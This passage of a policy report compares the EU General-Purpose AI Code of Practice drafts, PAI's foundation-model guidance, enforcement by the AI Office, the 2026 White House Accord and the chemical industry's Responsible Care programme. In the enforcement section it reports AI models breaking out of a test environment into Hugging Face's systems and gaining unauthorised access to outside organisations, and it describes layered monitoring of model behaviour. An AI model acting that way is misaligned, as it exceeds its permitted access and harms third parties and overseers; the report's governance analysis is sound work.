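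The final text restored some of what had been lost. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each provider to list risks that could be systemic, analyse them and identify those that are. The types they must consider include risks to fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. The four risks that were compulsory in the third draft remain so, whatever the analysis finds.

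A provider therefore must consider the risk of discrimination even if it did not foresee it, but can conclude after examining it that the risk is not systemic. The AI Office receives a report on the process and could challenge that conclusion. This requirement is weaker than the one in the second draft and somewhat stronger than the one in the third.

### The dataset check disappears

Under the first draft, an AI company buying books and articles from a data broker, for example, would have carried out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing the contract, as quoted by COMMUNIA (2024), an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights. The chairs encouraged companies to ask how the broker had dealt with authors who had opted out of AI training.

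The second draft was much more demanding. The company would have had to ask the broker for assurances about the works' copyright status and the broker's lawful access to them, and judge whether they were plausible. If the assurances fell short, as they often would for a free public dataset, the company would have had to examine random samples of the works.

Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof and make them "demonstrate proof of compliance". A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

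*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) called only for the company to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether whoever collected the data had used a crawler (a program that copies web pages) that obeyed robots.txt. Robots.txt is the file that lists what crawlers should leave alone on a website. Checking the data broker's website or sending the broker a question could be enough.

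The third draft narrowed what a company had to make "reasonable efforts" to do. Campaigners presented those words as the concession, but the second draft had already used them. A comparison by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Copyright and the Third Draft of the EU GPAI Code*, also describes the change as a narrower commitment. An honest answer about robots.txt gives a company little information about a collection of pirated books, because the pirate may never have crawled the publisher's website.

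The final text restored nothing that had been cut, and it removed this question too. *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, calls the result a "practical blind spot" because companies can license a dataset without asking in detail where it came from. Copyright law still applies to the data, but an author can hardly enforce it if she does not know that a dataset contains her book.

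According to COMMUNIA (2025), the chair said at the last meeting of all participants that the drafters were considering dropping the measure because all categories of stakeholders had criticised it. These stakeholders may have had opposite reasons. The third version gave companies one more task, but for authors it might have been worse than no measure if companies could cite a question about robots.txt as proof that they had been careful. The companies' influence is therefore easier to see in the March cut, which matched their complaint, than in the July deletion, which others may also have wanted.

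### Changes against the companies

The same copyright chapter also became stricter in one respect. The second draft called for "best efforts" to prevent a model from memorising its training data so closely that it could reproduce protected works. The third draft changed this to "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk" that a model would repeatedly reproduce such works. The final text requires technical safeguards to prevent such copying, which William Fry describes as a move from reducing a risk to actively preventing it. The final text also requires providers of open-source models to warn users against infringing uses.

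This was partly a return to the second draft, so more of what authors got was restored than new. But companies that had won softer wording in March lost it in July, which would be surprising if they had controlled the last three months of drafting.

The third draft still required companies to ban "copyright infringing uses of the model" in their terms of use, except for open-source models. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory mistakenly reported that this ban had turned into reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. The softer wording replaced a separate measure on memorisation.

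The rules on serious incidents, such as a model's part in a death or an attack on a power grid, became stricter for the companies. Under the second draft, companies would have kept their records for at least 12 months. Several participants thought this was too short, and the chairs raised it to 36 months in the third draft. They also replaced a general duty to report without undue delay with deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

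The second draft had let companies focus on a list of incidents that were easier to identify, which left out violations of fundamental rights. After objections, the chairs dropped that passage and gave companies 15 days to report these violations. Under the third draft, companies could choose whether to assess the risk of discrimination before release, but a company whose model had contributed to serious illegal discrimination might still have to report it afterwards.

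### Outside evaluation moves in both directions

In the second draft, the chairs set out the disagreement over outside evaluation unusually clearly. Companies wanted it to be voluntary or at least rare. They said that there were too few qualified evaluators, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other stakeholders continued to insist on mandatory independent testing before every release.

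In December the chairs compromised by requiring outside assessors only for some risks. A company needed them unless it had the expertise to assess the risk itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond those of models already on the EU market. If it looked in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could disagree with the assessors if it said so in its report to the AI Office.

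In March, the chairs extended the requirement to every systemic risk that the company had identified. They also defined independence to exclude evaluators that depended financially on the company. If a company found no evaluator, an explanation was no longer enough, and it had to count the missing assessment as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

But the third draft also added ways for companies to avoid outside assessment. A company did not need outside assessors if its model was derived from one that had already passed the process, or was at least as safe as a comparable model on the market. It could reject an evaluator that would not protect trade secrets, even if that left it with no evaluator. The requirement would begin only in November 2025, because stakeholders had said the supply of evaluators was still immature.

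The exemption for similar models makes sense when it saves a laboratory from repeating the same tests on a slightly cheaper version of a model. But the company makes the comparison, so the exemption is risky if "similar" becomes a matter of opinion. The chairs raised a similar concern beside a related measure, writing that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asking for critical feedback.

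The rules for researchers who study a model after its release also became stricter on access but looser on publication. "Non-restrictive" access became access through the company's interface, with stricter conditions for versions without safeguards. Researchers would have to wait at most 30 days before publishing their findings, unless publication would significantly increase the risk. An indicator in the second draft had been based on a 60-day wait.

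The final chapter still requires independent evaluators to test models for systemic risks before release, although some providers had wanted this measure to be purely voluntary. It makes exceptions for similarly safe models and for companies that searched in time but could not appoint anyone suitable. The requirement now covers only tests of the model, while the third draft also covered the wider risk assessment. This change matters because a company's model can pass a well-designed test and the company can still misjudge what the result means for the public.

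### Reasons and complaints

In a closing statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the chairs of the safety chapter said that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They had written it for about five to 15 providers, and they thought the Commission should narrow the rules' scope if the AI Act's computing threshold eventually covered hundreds of models.

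This assumption helps explain some of the wording. A rule that suits OpenAI or Google may be too expensive for a company with 40 employees, so drafters have a reason to add exceptions when they are unsure how many small companies the rule will cover. The statement doesn't say which trade-offs the chairs regretted, or which constraints came from the law and which from the AI Office's reading of it.

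Industry associations still thought the final text was too demanding. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, said on publication that it placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers. The complaint suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted, and the clauses on copying and outside evaluation confirm this. But an association has good reason to complain about almost any text, because the Commission can revise the Code and has yet to decide how strictly to enforce it.

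Both sides disliked the Code, but that doesn't show it was balanced either. If one side asks for far more than it expects to get, a text halfway between the two demands will favour that side.

### PAI's year of revision

PAI gave the public twelve weeks, until January 2024, to comment on its guidance, while the AI Office gave less than three weeks for the EU's third draft. PAI first promised an updated version for spring 2024 but released the expanded guidance that November.

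The work in between was mostly about open models and included the workshop with GitHub and the July report that followed. In November, PAI extended the guidance beyond a model's original developers to companies that adapt the model, services that host it for download, and developers that build applications with it.

The extension filled a gap. Someone can take an open image generator, retrain it to make sexual images of children and upload the new version to a hosting service. The original provider can filter its training data and test the model before release, but it cannot recall the copies. The hosting service can remove the altered version and an application developer can block certain requests, but guidance for the provider alone would not reach either of them.

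Civil society groups made the opposite complaint in the EU, where they objected to leaving the assessment of some risks solely to the companies that build finished products. These companies often can't see the training data or change the model, and many are small. If a hiring tool discriminates because of a bias in the underlying model, the company that built the tool may be able to detect the problem but not remove its cause.

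One test is whether the new duties add to the provider's or replace them. PAI mostly passes, because it kept separate guidelines for providers and did not shorten its list for closed frontier models. The EU chairs, however, removed a duty from providers when they took discrimination off the compulsory list, and they justified this partly by pointing to the rules on finished systems. The civil society objection is therefore stronger against the EU's third draft than against PAI's expansion.

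PAI's extension could still weaken the pressure on providers. When four kinds of company have guidelines but no legal duty to follow them, each can blame another after an accident. PAI could reduce this problem by stating which company must act first on each risk and what it must tell the others.

PAI says feedback led to the extension, but it doesn't appear to have published the comments or a point-by-point reply to them. Readers can't tell how many people commented, whether the idea came from a rights group or a model provider, or which requests PAI rejected. The providers in its Working Group had an interest in sharing responsibility. But the new guidelines for hosting services also apply to Microsoft's GitHub, so the extension did not suit every large company equally.

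PAI could have settled much of this by publishing a short table of the main requests and its answer to each, without naming anyone who preferred to remain anonymous. The EU chairs' explanations are less complete than such a table, but they at least show how the chairs responded when providers and others disagreed about outside evaluation.

### Who supplies the evidence

In the United States, federal agencies usually have to publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. This let Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) study who gives regulators evidence about AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. After removing very short comments, mass mailings and other unsuitable files, they used language models to extract and classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

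The study found that, in comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, and civil society groups more than three times as many. This pattern is the opposite of "information capture", scholars' term for the danger that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical studies.

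Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. The paper suggests that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations. A regulator that counted only the companies' own comments would therefore underestimate how much evidence the industry supplies.

Companies were not unusually likely to cite their own work either. More than half of the organisations did so at least once, and 38 of them, including 13 civil society groups and nine universities, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. In the figures on research articles, 40% of the works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures don't support the authors' suggestion that businesses cite their own research most often, which they say could be a form of capture. Businesses did stand out for citing more of their own work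 that had not been peer reviewed, which made up 64% of their self-cited research, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. They say "alone" because companies can also lobby officials, speak to the media and testify before Congress.

The study counts citations, which are only one kind of evidence. An engineer's statement that a safety test takes three weeks needs no citation, but it may change a draft more than citing ten academic papers would. The study cites a survey of 115 former officials of the US environmental regulator, in which respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. In the EU, model providers could offer both in their private workshops.

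Supplying evidence also does not guarantee influence. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study, of 854 rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite comments mainly to show a court that they read them.

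Researchers could make the same count for the EU Code if the Commission published the 1,117 submissions from its consultation and the first two drafts, with trade secrets removed. They could then check whether Google and Microsoft were the only ones to ask for discrimination to become optional, and what each group said about the dataset check.

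## Getting firms to sign and checking that they comply

When the final EU Code came out in July 2025, every model provider had to decide whether to sign it. PAI's guidance requires no such decision, and a company can adopt all, some or none of it without telling anyone. The EU publishes a list of the Code's signatories, and since August 2026 an EU office has been able to demand evidence from them. Almost all the evidence about compliance with the other voluntary texts comes from what companies choose to publish.

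### Why companies adopt a voluntary text

A company that must prove to EU regulators that it manages its risks properly can largely learn in advance from the EU Code what proof they will accept. The European Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. These benefits are probably the best reason to sign, but they exist only where there is a law to comply with.

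Concern for their reputations can lead firms to sign even without a law. According to *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a commentary from the British policy institute Chatham House, many technology companies protested but signed rather than risk non-compliance or damage to their reputations. Google's Kent Walker, for example, promised that the company would sign but warned that the Code could slow AI development in Europe. A public list of signatories adds to the pressure because journalists can see which firms are missing.

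Companies may also sign because they expect regulation. Some adopt a text early to prepare for a law, while others hope to show that no law is needed, and outsiders can't tell from a signature which motive a company has. In interviews for *Regulating Reality*, a policymaker said that companies send the US standards agency NIST "Valentine's Day cards because NIST is voluntary". Someone from industry called voluntary guidelines "an important first step" towards agreement and wanted legislation to draw on them.

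Liability can encourage or discourage firms from signing. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and it could use a widely accepted protocol as the standard. A company that followed the protocol could then cite this as evidence of reasonable care. But a company that publicly promises to follow a protocol and then breaks that promise may face a claim that it misled customers or investors.

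Companies therefore have something to gain by signing, but the convener's need for signatures gave them leverage throughout the EU drafting. The largest providers had the most leverage because the Code would have missed many of the most widely used models without OpenAI and Google, while few people would have noticed if a start-up didn't sign.

Under Article 56, the Commission could have adopted binding common rules for the same duties if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Companies that demanded too many concessions therefore risked getting rules they could not decline. This threat was probably weaker than it appears, because the Commission would have needed time to write the rules and was promising not to add burdens. PAI could not impose rules, so if companies disliked its guidance, it could only soften the text or publish something they would ignore.

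### Who signed the EU Code

The EU Code had 24 reported signatories in early 2026. By April, the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. New signatures can take time to appear on the list.

The 28 signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but also little-known companies such as Accexible, Lawise and Open Hippo. No large Chinese provider has signed. The total is a poor measure of the Code's reach, because the safety chapter is meant for about five to 15 providers and has no practical effect on many signatories.

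Meeting with the drafters did not guarantee that a company would sign. Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the copyright work, recorded meetings with eight companies that develop models. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the other five, Adobe, Alibaba, Hugging Face, Meta and Midjourney, were not on the April list of signatories.

Meta publicly refused to sign about a week after the final text came out. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties" for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also said the Code would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. The heads of several large European companies had raised similar concerns and asked for a two-year delay.

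Kaplan's reported statement is hard to test because it does not identify any particular measure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of how the Act applies to AI systems that act with little supervision, gives his second point some support. It finds that the Act has relatively little on malicious misuse, whereas the Code contains extensive measures against it. But the Act does require providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks and protect their models from attack. A code that explains how to do this will naturally be more detailed than the law, so the extra detail is not necessarily overreach.

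His first point is odder, since legal certainty is the main benefit of signing. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models and could not control what other people did with their copies. It may therefore have doubted that it could keep some of the Code's promises, such as to prevent a model from reproducing copyrighted works.

Meta refused to sign even though the drafters had softened several clauses that companies disliked. Most of its large Western competitors signed anyway. The drafters could perhaps have risked losing another signature to keep a clause they thought important, though they could not have known this at the time.

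xAI signed only the chapter with the heaviest safety duties, not the other two, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Letting companies sign chapters separately brings in some that would have refused the whole Code, but it also lets them pick the parts that suit them.

### What signing changes in law

Signing the Code changes how a provider shows that it has met its duties under the AI Act, but not the duties themselves. The AI Office can check a signatory's conduct against the Code, while a company that has not signed must first explain why its own methods are good enough, for example through the gap analysis the Commission suggests.

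A signatory with a frontier model must appoint independent evaluators unless one of the Code's exceptions applies. A non-signatory could have its own staff do the evaluations, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that this met the Act's requirement for evaluations that reflect the state of the art. That would be difficult if most of its competitors were using independent evaluators.

The Code may therefore influence companies that rejected it. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Strictly, a non-signatory must comply with the Act, not the chapters. If Mätzler's wording reflects how officials think, companies gained less by refusing to sign than they may have hoped, and the disputes over the drafts mattered to every provider in the EU.

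The AI Office can still decide that a signatory has broken the law, because following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. The arrangement is temporary. Once the EU has harmonised technical standards for these models, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply, a presumption the Code does not provide.

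### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's availability. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, which for a large company is the percentage.

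The AI Office has a small staff for this task. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

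The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler describes its earlier approach as very cooperative. He reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not say which companies received them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies that refused to sign are getting more questions, as the Commission had warned they might.

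The requests followed a series of security incidents at AI companies. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, running in a test environment, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, includes his criticism. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the dispute may be about how quickly it did so.

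The Commission took a firmer tone in September. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that AI companies should get their house in order and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that by 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about cyberattacks by their AI systems.

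Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises, reports that the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, which the Office had judged insufficient. Virkkunen said the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

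Both companies received formal questions even though they had signed the Code. When PAI finds a company's disclosures thin, it can ask for more, but the company can refuse without penalty. The Act, by contrast, lets the AI Office fine a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer.

It is less clear whether the Act applies to these incidents, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree. One likely difficulty is that the Act excludes models still in research or prototyping, and OpenAI's agent escaped from a test. If the lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority are right, the law that gives the Code its force does not cover some of the most serious incidents so far.

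The AI Office has published no fine or order against a provider, though four months is a short time in which to expect one. It has opened three channels for outside information: the public and organisations can complain about suspected violations, companies that build on a model can report its provider, and people who work with providers can report problems confidentially. Civil society groups can therefore take part in enforcement without being invited. But they need facts to make a useful complaint, and most of the relevant documents stay with the companies and the Office.

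### What PAI did after publishing

When PAI released its guidance in October 2023, it promised to form a group that would publish case examples every year. Three years later, no such series appears to exist for the guidance. PAI also doesn't seem to keep a public list of companies that have adopted it. An outsider who wants to know whether Google or Meta follows the baseline practices would have to work it out from the company's own documents.

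PAI did look at the industry's conduct as a whole. For *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya), it held working group discussions and a workshop to decide what providers should document once a model is in use, then reviewed what they were already doing.

| Practice | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Share information on how people use the model | Little evidence of sharing, with Anthropic's usage reports as an early exception; outsiders fill the gap with surveys and investigations |
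| Support research on effects on society | Civil society groups and academics do much of the work on jobs and the environment |
| Report incidents and violations of the rules of use | Providers that control access monitor for abuse, but few organisations share summaries of what they find |
| Share user feedback | Most providers collect feedback, but they rarely summarise it or explain how they respond |

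Providers therefore hold at least some of the information that researchers and regulators want, and generally do not share it. PAI's guidance only recommends regular reports on usage and violations, so this does not show that providers are violating it. The review is better evidence of how low the guidance sets the minimum than of whether companies are acting in good faith.

Some obstacles are practical. The company that trains a model may never see how people use an application built on it, and the application's developer may be unable to share its data for privacy reasons. Providers of open models have even less information. Pratt and Tanjaya also describe "finger-pointing" between companies because nobody has agreed who should report what. PAI extended its guidance to more kinds of company in 2024 but evidently did not settle this question.

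Companies also have reasons not to publish the harm a model has done, since doing so can attract lawsuits, worry customers and reveal trade secrets. PAI's review concludes that policymakers may need to require disclosure where companies' incentives conflict with society's interests. This conclusion is notable because PAI specialises in voluntary guidance and has technology companies among its members and funders.

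### The synthetic media framework

PAI's work on synthetic media shows that it can get companies to report on themselves. In 2023 it published a voluntary framework for people who make or distribute AI-generated images, video and audio, or who build the tools for doing so. The framework covers consent, disclosure, and harmful and responsible uses. Its supporters then published case studies on how they had applied it to real problems.

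A case study can explain why a company chose a particular label or refused a request, which formal policies rarely do. But the company usually chooses the case and has little reason to pick an embarrassing one. A collection of case studies can show that a practice is possible, but not how often companies follow it. Reporting was probably easier under the framework than it would have been under the foundation model guidance, because the framework has a narrower subject and an identifiable group of supporters. The guidance covers topics ranging from carbon emissions to bioweapons.

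The best account of how participants saw this process is *Regulating Reality*, for which Claire Leibowicz of the Oxford Internet Institute interviewed 23 people for an hour each. Thirteen worked for organisations that had taken part in the framework or in an earlier PAI project, which advised on Facebook's competition to detect deepfakes. Seven of the thirteen came from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were policymakers from Europe and North America who had not taken part. Leibowicz included them partly because they might be more critical.

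Many interviewees thought voluntary guidance could help set norms and inform regulation but could not replace it. One person from industry who had worked on voluntary commitments said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though they did reveal what motivated the companies that joined. The same person was surprised by how hard companies found it to reach even minimal agreement.

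Some participants thought guidelines could also encourage employees to argue for better practices within their own companies. Early, continuing conversations could help people "stretch their institutional perspective", as a civil society participant put it. If so, counting signatures misses part of the effect. That part would be very hard to measure, because companies rarely disclose that an employee persuaded them to change a practice.

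Another civil society participant valued PAI's independence but thought it was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy". This person still saw "just enough distance", because PAI would lose its identity if it did too much for industry. PAI depends on companies' donations and cooperation, which gives it good reason to avoid naming the worst performers. That could help explain why it studies the whole industry and does not publish a ranking of companies.

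Leibowicz had worked directly on both PAI projects. She says her experience in the field made interviewees more open, which is plausible, but some may have spoken more kindly about PAI to her than they would have to a stranger. Several people declined interviews because of constraints from their employers. The main limitation is that the study records what participants thought about voluntary guidance, not whether their companies followed it.

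### Scoring the promises of 2023

The best measure of companies' conduct comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored the 16 companies that had made the White House commitments by 2024. They used 30 indicators and gave credit only for what companies had disclosed publicly. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%.

Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the provider's safeguards.

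These figures probably understate what companies do. A company might have excellent security but say little about it to avoid helping attackers. Some of the 16 companies also had few valuable weights to protect. But if a company promised to publish reports on its model's limits and published nothing, it failed to comply.

The scores can also overstate the effect of the commitments. A company that tested its models before July 2023 would get credit for continuing, even though its promise had changed nothing. To measure the effect of signing, someone would have to score the same companies before and after they signed, or compare them with similar companies that never signed.

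Later work has mostly measured other things. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks that companies write, and PAI reviewed the industry without scoring individual firms. No one appears to have published a comparable score for the EU Code's signatories. The AI Office could do this much better than outside researchers because it can ask for unpublished documents. Even a summary without company names would show which measures signatories find hardest to follow.

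### The White House Accord

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The regulator would be modelled on Finra, the private body that supervises stockbrokers in the United States. But the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September, is a short voluntary text. Its title uses the administration's new name for AI.

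*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether the models break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

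The signatories overlap only partly with those of the EU Code:

| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | EU Code, April 2026 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (listed by the White House as SpaceX) | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |

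Meta signed both American texts, which no regulator can enforce, but refused to sign the EU Code. This fits the idea that companies sign more readily when signing has no legal consequences. Amazon and Microsoft fit it less well, since they made the 2023 commitments and signed the EU Code but did not sign the Accord. The White House may not have asked them to.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements and contains no penalties, though it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually be sensible. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies taking responsibility for safety. A company that breaks its promises risks bad publicity and perhaps the displeasure of the administration, which may worry companies that need the administration's goodwill on other matters.

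The text had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls. The wording on board oversight is weaker. Companies "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by the same date, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

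An outsider can check most of these steps if the companies announce them, which is an improvement on many of the 2023 promises. But a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and its reports go to the company's board, with no stated duty to publish them. The auditor may also start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against.

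The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from within the auditing business, argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones. The argument is sound, although auditors would profit from high barriers to entry. A company under pressure to release a model has a reason to choose the auditor that promises fewer difficult questions. The EU Code's drafters had tried to deal with this problem in their third draft by excluding evaluators that depended financially on the provider.

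The companies appear to be responsible for the standards due in January. The White House describes them as "minimum internal standards", and the companies are to meet regularly under the Accord to agree on standards and best practices. Each company may therefore write its own, perhaps after consulting the others. Neither the companies nor the White House has said who is drafting the standards or released a draft for comment.

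Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects a more formal arrangement to follow. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicts that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, will let the six companies set up a self-regulatory body. Clayton oversaw one such body, Finra, when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

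Nguyen thinks nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define safety and decide who judges it. He wants public-interest groups to join the new body as advisers, with the right to object publicly or appeal to a government overseer when companies reject their advice. His proposal would in some respects give civil society groups more than they had in PAI's process, where they had neither the votes nor a formal appeal of this kind. But the Accord's reported terms include no role for civil society, and the published accounts of the December meeting mention only officials and the six companies.

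## What voluntary schemes achieved in other industries

The voluntary AI texts are only a few years old, and nobody has compared companies that adopted them with companies that did not. Researchers have made that comparison for the American chemical industry, and others have studied dozens of multistakeholder schemes for products from coffee to toys. Most of the results are disappointing, though they suggest what a scheme needs in order to work.

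### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes. Chemical executives made up the association's board, so the programme's governance resembled the Frontier Model Forum's more than PAI's.

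Every member of the association had to adopt the codes, which contained over 100 management practices but no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out in their 2000 study of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One board member called the association's enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", as it could expel members but had never done so.

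King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. 130 of these firms were members in 1990, and 160 were in 1996.

Raw totals would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others and large plants emit more than small ones. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and added them up to get a plant's emissions, E. For each narrow sector and year, they then estimated what a plant of size s would normally emit:

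E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Each plant's score was the difference, E − E*, expressed on a standard scale. A positive score meant that the plant was dirtier than similar plants. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with more weight for larger plants.

Members were dirtier than their peers and more likely to work in dirty sectors. They were also larger and better known. After the programme began, they improved their scores more slowly than non-members.

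The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but the programme's members did not make the fastest reductions. In one version of the analysis, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

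The finding that members did worse is uncertain. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, although that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that membership showed no sign of speeding up improvement.

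### Why poor performers join

One explanation is adverse selection. A company with a bad record has more to fear from lawsuits, campaigners and inspectors, so it gains more from saying that it follows the industry's accepted practices. If the scheme cannot keep such companies out, outsiders can no longer tell from membership which companies are careful. A second explanation is moral hazard, in which members skip the expensive work because nobody checks. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds a third, free riding. The whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

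Firms that joined the association between 1991 and 1996, when the Responsible Care codes were already a condition of membership, were dirtier than those that stayed out, which is some evidence of adverse selection. Members as a whole were also dirtier, but that is weaker evidence, because many had presumably joined before the association adopted Responsible Care and may simply have been the kind of company that joins a trade body. Attracting poor performers is not necessarily bad for a scheme, since they have the most to learn, but Responsible Care failed to make them improve any faster than anyone else.

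An AI company with weak safeguards could have similar reasons to sign a protocol. A list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of which companies are safest, unless someone checks what they do after signing.

### What outside certification added

The chemical industry responded to criticism. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, all members of Responsible Care needed outside certification.

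Researchers could then test whether the scheme had fallen short because it lacked outside checks. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

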